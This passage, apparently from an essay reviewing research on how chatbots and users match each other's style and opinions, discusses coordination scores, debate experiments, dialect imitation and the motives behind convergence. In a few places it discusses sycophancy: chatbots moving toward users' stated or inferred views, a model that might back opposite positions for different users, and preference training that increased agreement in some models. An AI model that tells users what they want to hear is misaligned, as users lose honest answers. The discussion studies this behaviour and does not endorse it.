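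This is plausible, but similar scores don't necessarily mean that users respond equally strongly, because ChatGPT's long messages can lower its users' coordination scores. Suppose that 30 percent of ChatGPT's messages lack some feature, compared with 70 percent of a human partner's. A user who scores .035 with ChatGPT, the average for function words in English, must then be 11.7 percentage points more likely to use the feature after a ChatGPT message that contains it than after one that doesn't. A score of .036 with the human partner, the average in DailyDialog, requires a difference of only 5.1 points. With these invented rates, the user would be responding more than twice as strongly to ChatGPT. The length of the user's own messages could bias the comparison in the opposite direction, so the scores don't show whether users respond more strongly to ChatGPT or to people.

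In the other languages, where Blevins had no human conversations for comparison, users' average scores ranged from .016 in Chinese to .052 in Italian.

Users and ChatGPT may influence each other's use of negations. Users matched ChatGPT's negations much more than people matched each other's, and Blevins suggests that users may be responding to ChatGPT's own strong convergence. The subject matter could also explain the result, since people troubleshooting a program repeatedly write that something does not work. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to a chatbot that closely matches their style or one that keeps its own style. If users reciprocate convergence, those assigned to the first chatbot should converge more.

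People seem to influence models' opinions more than models influence theirs. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* by Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), 266 people considered topics from a set of 50 controversial ones, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement written by a model, some debated a standard chatbot, and others debated a chatbot that had information about them. The participants' opinions hardly changed, while the chatbots' positions moved substantially toward theirs. Both sides moved more with the personalised chatbot, and changes were most likely when participants told personal stories.

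It isn't clear how much of this asymmetry is peculiar to machines. Participants had written down and rated their opinions before the debate, and people often stick to a view they have just committed to. Participants also reported their own final opinions, whereas the researchers judged the chatbot's position from what it wrote. A person may concede several points in conversation and then choose the same number as before on a rating scale. The experiment also didn't include debates between two people, who might have made the same polite concessions to each other.

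### How listeners react

Users tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers assigned the model a position and told it to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants who happened to share its position found it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Sharing its personality had little effect, though introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and competent.

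The preference for a like-minded partner resembles what Giles would expect of people. It also gives developers who train on user ratings reason to expect more agreement, whether or not they want it. But the model in this experiment kept its assigned position throughout, so participants were reacting to similarity, not to accommodation. Users might trust a chatbot less if they discovered that it had supported space exploration to one person and opposed it to another, even if they had enjoyed the conversation.

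The evidence on matching a user's style is much more limited. In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, a bachelor's thesis by Buckley McMahon (2026), participants, mostly students and acquaintances, debated six topics with GPT-4o-mini. In three debates, the model was instructed to match the participant's style, with a target language style matching (LSM) score of 0.80. In the other three, the aim was a different style, with a target of 0.25. On average, participants trusted the matching version more but changed their opinions more after debating the other version, though neither difference was statistically significant.

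Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. To write differently from the participant, the model played either an analyst who relied on evidence or a policy adviser who used formal language. Either character might be persuasive for reasons unrelated to style matching. The matching version was always called Star and the other Sun, so a preference for one name could also have affected the ratings.

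Human reactions to matching depend on the setting. Buckley McMahon describes a study by van Baaren and colleagues in which waitresses received larger tips when they repeated customers' orders word for word than when they paraphrased them. In another, by Bowen and colleagues, couples with higher language style matching (LSM) expressed more positive emotion when discussing one partner's problem, but less when discussing a source of stress in the relationship. A high LSM score therefore doesn't always indicate a more positive conversation.

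Imitating a minority dialect carries a greater risk of over-accommodation. Some models can write African American English on request, but the caricatures that Bassignana and colleagues found suggest how this might go wrong. A model might drop verb endings everywhere because it associates that feature with the dialect, although speakers drop them only under certain conditions. Text measures can't determine whether a reader would feel mocked, and readers may disagree, as patients did about the nurses' baby talk. Even an accurate imitation might offend someone who sees it as a machine pretending to belong to their community, while another reader might welcome a reply that doesn't correct their English.

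To measure over-accommodation, researchers would need to ask speakers of a dialect to rate replies with the same content written in an accurate imitation of the dialect, an exaggerated imitation and standard English. They could also vary whether these readers thought the writer was a chatbot, an outsider or a member of their community. If accurate imitations offended readers only when they came from an outsider or a chatbot, the writer's group membership would matter to readers even though the model has no group of its own.

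### Whether accommodation requires a motive

One could object that models don't accommodate at all. Giles explains convergence largely by a wish for approval and divergence by loyalty to a group. A chatbot has no group to be loyal to, and it is doubtful that it wants anyone's approval. On this view, a model's matching resembles human accommodation only in outward behavior.

The objection would also rule out much of human alignment, which doesn't seem to require these motives either. Weatherholtz and colleagues' participants aligned with a recorded speaker who would never hear them, so they could not have won that speaker's approval. *Lexical alignment in triadic communication* reports an experiment in which medical students used a flow chart to answer a patient's email. When the email used everyday medical terms and the chart used technical ones, or the reverse, the students used both kinds.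 They therefore aligned partly with a document, and not only with a person they might have wanted to please.

If accommodation means adjusting to a conversation partner, models can accommodate without a motive. Xu and colleagues prefer to reserve the word for intentional adjustment and call automatic adjustment alignment. They suspect that changes in function words are mostly automatic, because message length explains them better than the speaker's power does. In their terms, ChatGPT's high coordination scores would be evidence of alignment and would have little bearing on whether it accommodates. The dispute is partly about a word, but the distinction is useful because the two processes should respond to different things.

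But priming doesn't explain everything people do, as the Welsh learners showed. Buckley McMahon recounts the 1975 trial of a Boston doctor charged with manslaughter over an abortion he had performed. The prosecutor said "baby" and the defence lawyer said "fetus". Each heard the other's word repeatedly, which should have made it easier to use, but accepting it would have conceded part of the case.

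A model could reproduce even this behaviour without having an identity to defend. Its training text includes examples of lawyers who refuse to use each other's terms and Welsh speakers who resent English visitors. If it is prompted to play the defence lawyer, it can predict that such a person would keep saying "fetus". Divergence while playing a character therefore shows that a model can represent group loyalty, but not that it has any.

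This leaves at least three possible explanations for a model's convergence. The model may copy nearby text, it may have learned how people usually write to a given kind of listener, or training may have rewarded it for winning approval. More than one can apply at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Test | Copying nearby text | Learned human habits | Training for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
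| Describe the user but include none of their writing | No convergence on the user's style | Convergence on the style people would use | Convergence if such users tend to reward it |
| Move the user's wording into a quoted document by someone else | Matching continues | Less matching | Less matching |
| Have the user insult the group to which the model's character belongs | No special effect | Divergence, at least sometimes | An attempt to placate the user |
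| Compare the model before and after preference training | Matching already present | Matching already present | Matching increases if raters reward it |

For political stance, the first test suggests that copying isn't the complete explanation, since models moved toward a conservative user who had offered no opinion on the subject. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, that a model learned what people say to conservatives or that it learned which answers conservatives prefer. The last test is also inconclusive, because preference training increased sycophancy in some models and reduced it in others.

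To test register this way, the requests would need to have the same length and content, because ordinary chat logs combine too many influences. The test with a quoted document seems especially promising. A user could paste in a casually written email and ask about it in formal English. If the reply became casual, the model would be matching the email's author, who isn't part of the conversation. People also do this to some extent, as the medical students did, so it would be useful to compare how much more weight people and models each give to their partner's words than to the document's.

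How long the effect lasts could also distinguish models from people. *Does Syntactic Alignment Effectively Influence How Speakers Are Perceived* notes that researchers explain automatic alignment by residual activation, implicit learning or both. Residual activation makes a construction easier to use because the speaker has just processed it, while implicit learning changes the speaker's later habits. A chatbot's trained parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so without stored memory any convergence should disappear when a new one begins. A person may still use an unusual phrase the day after picking it up from someone.
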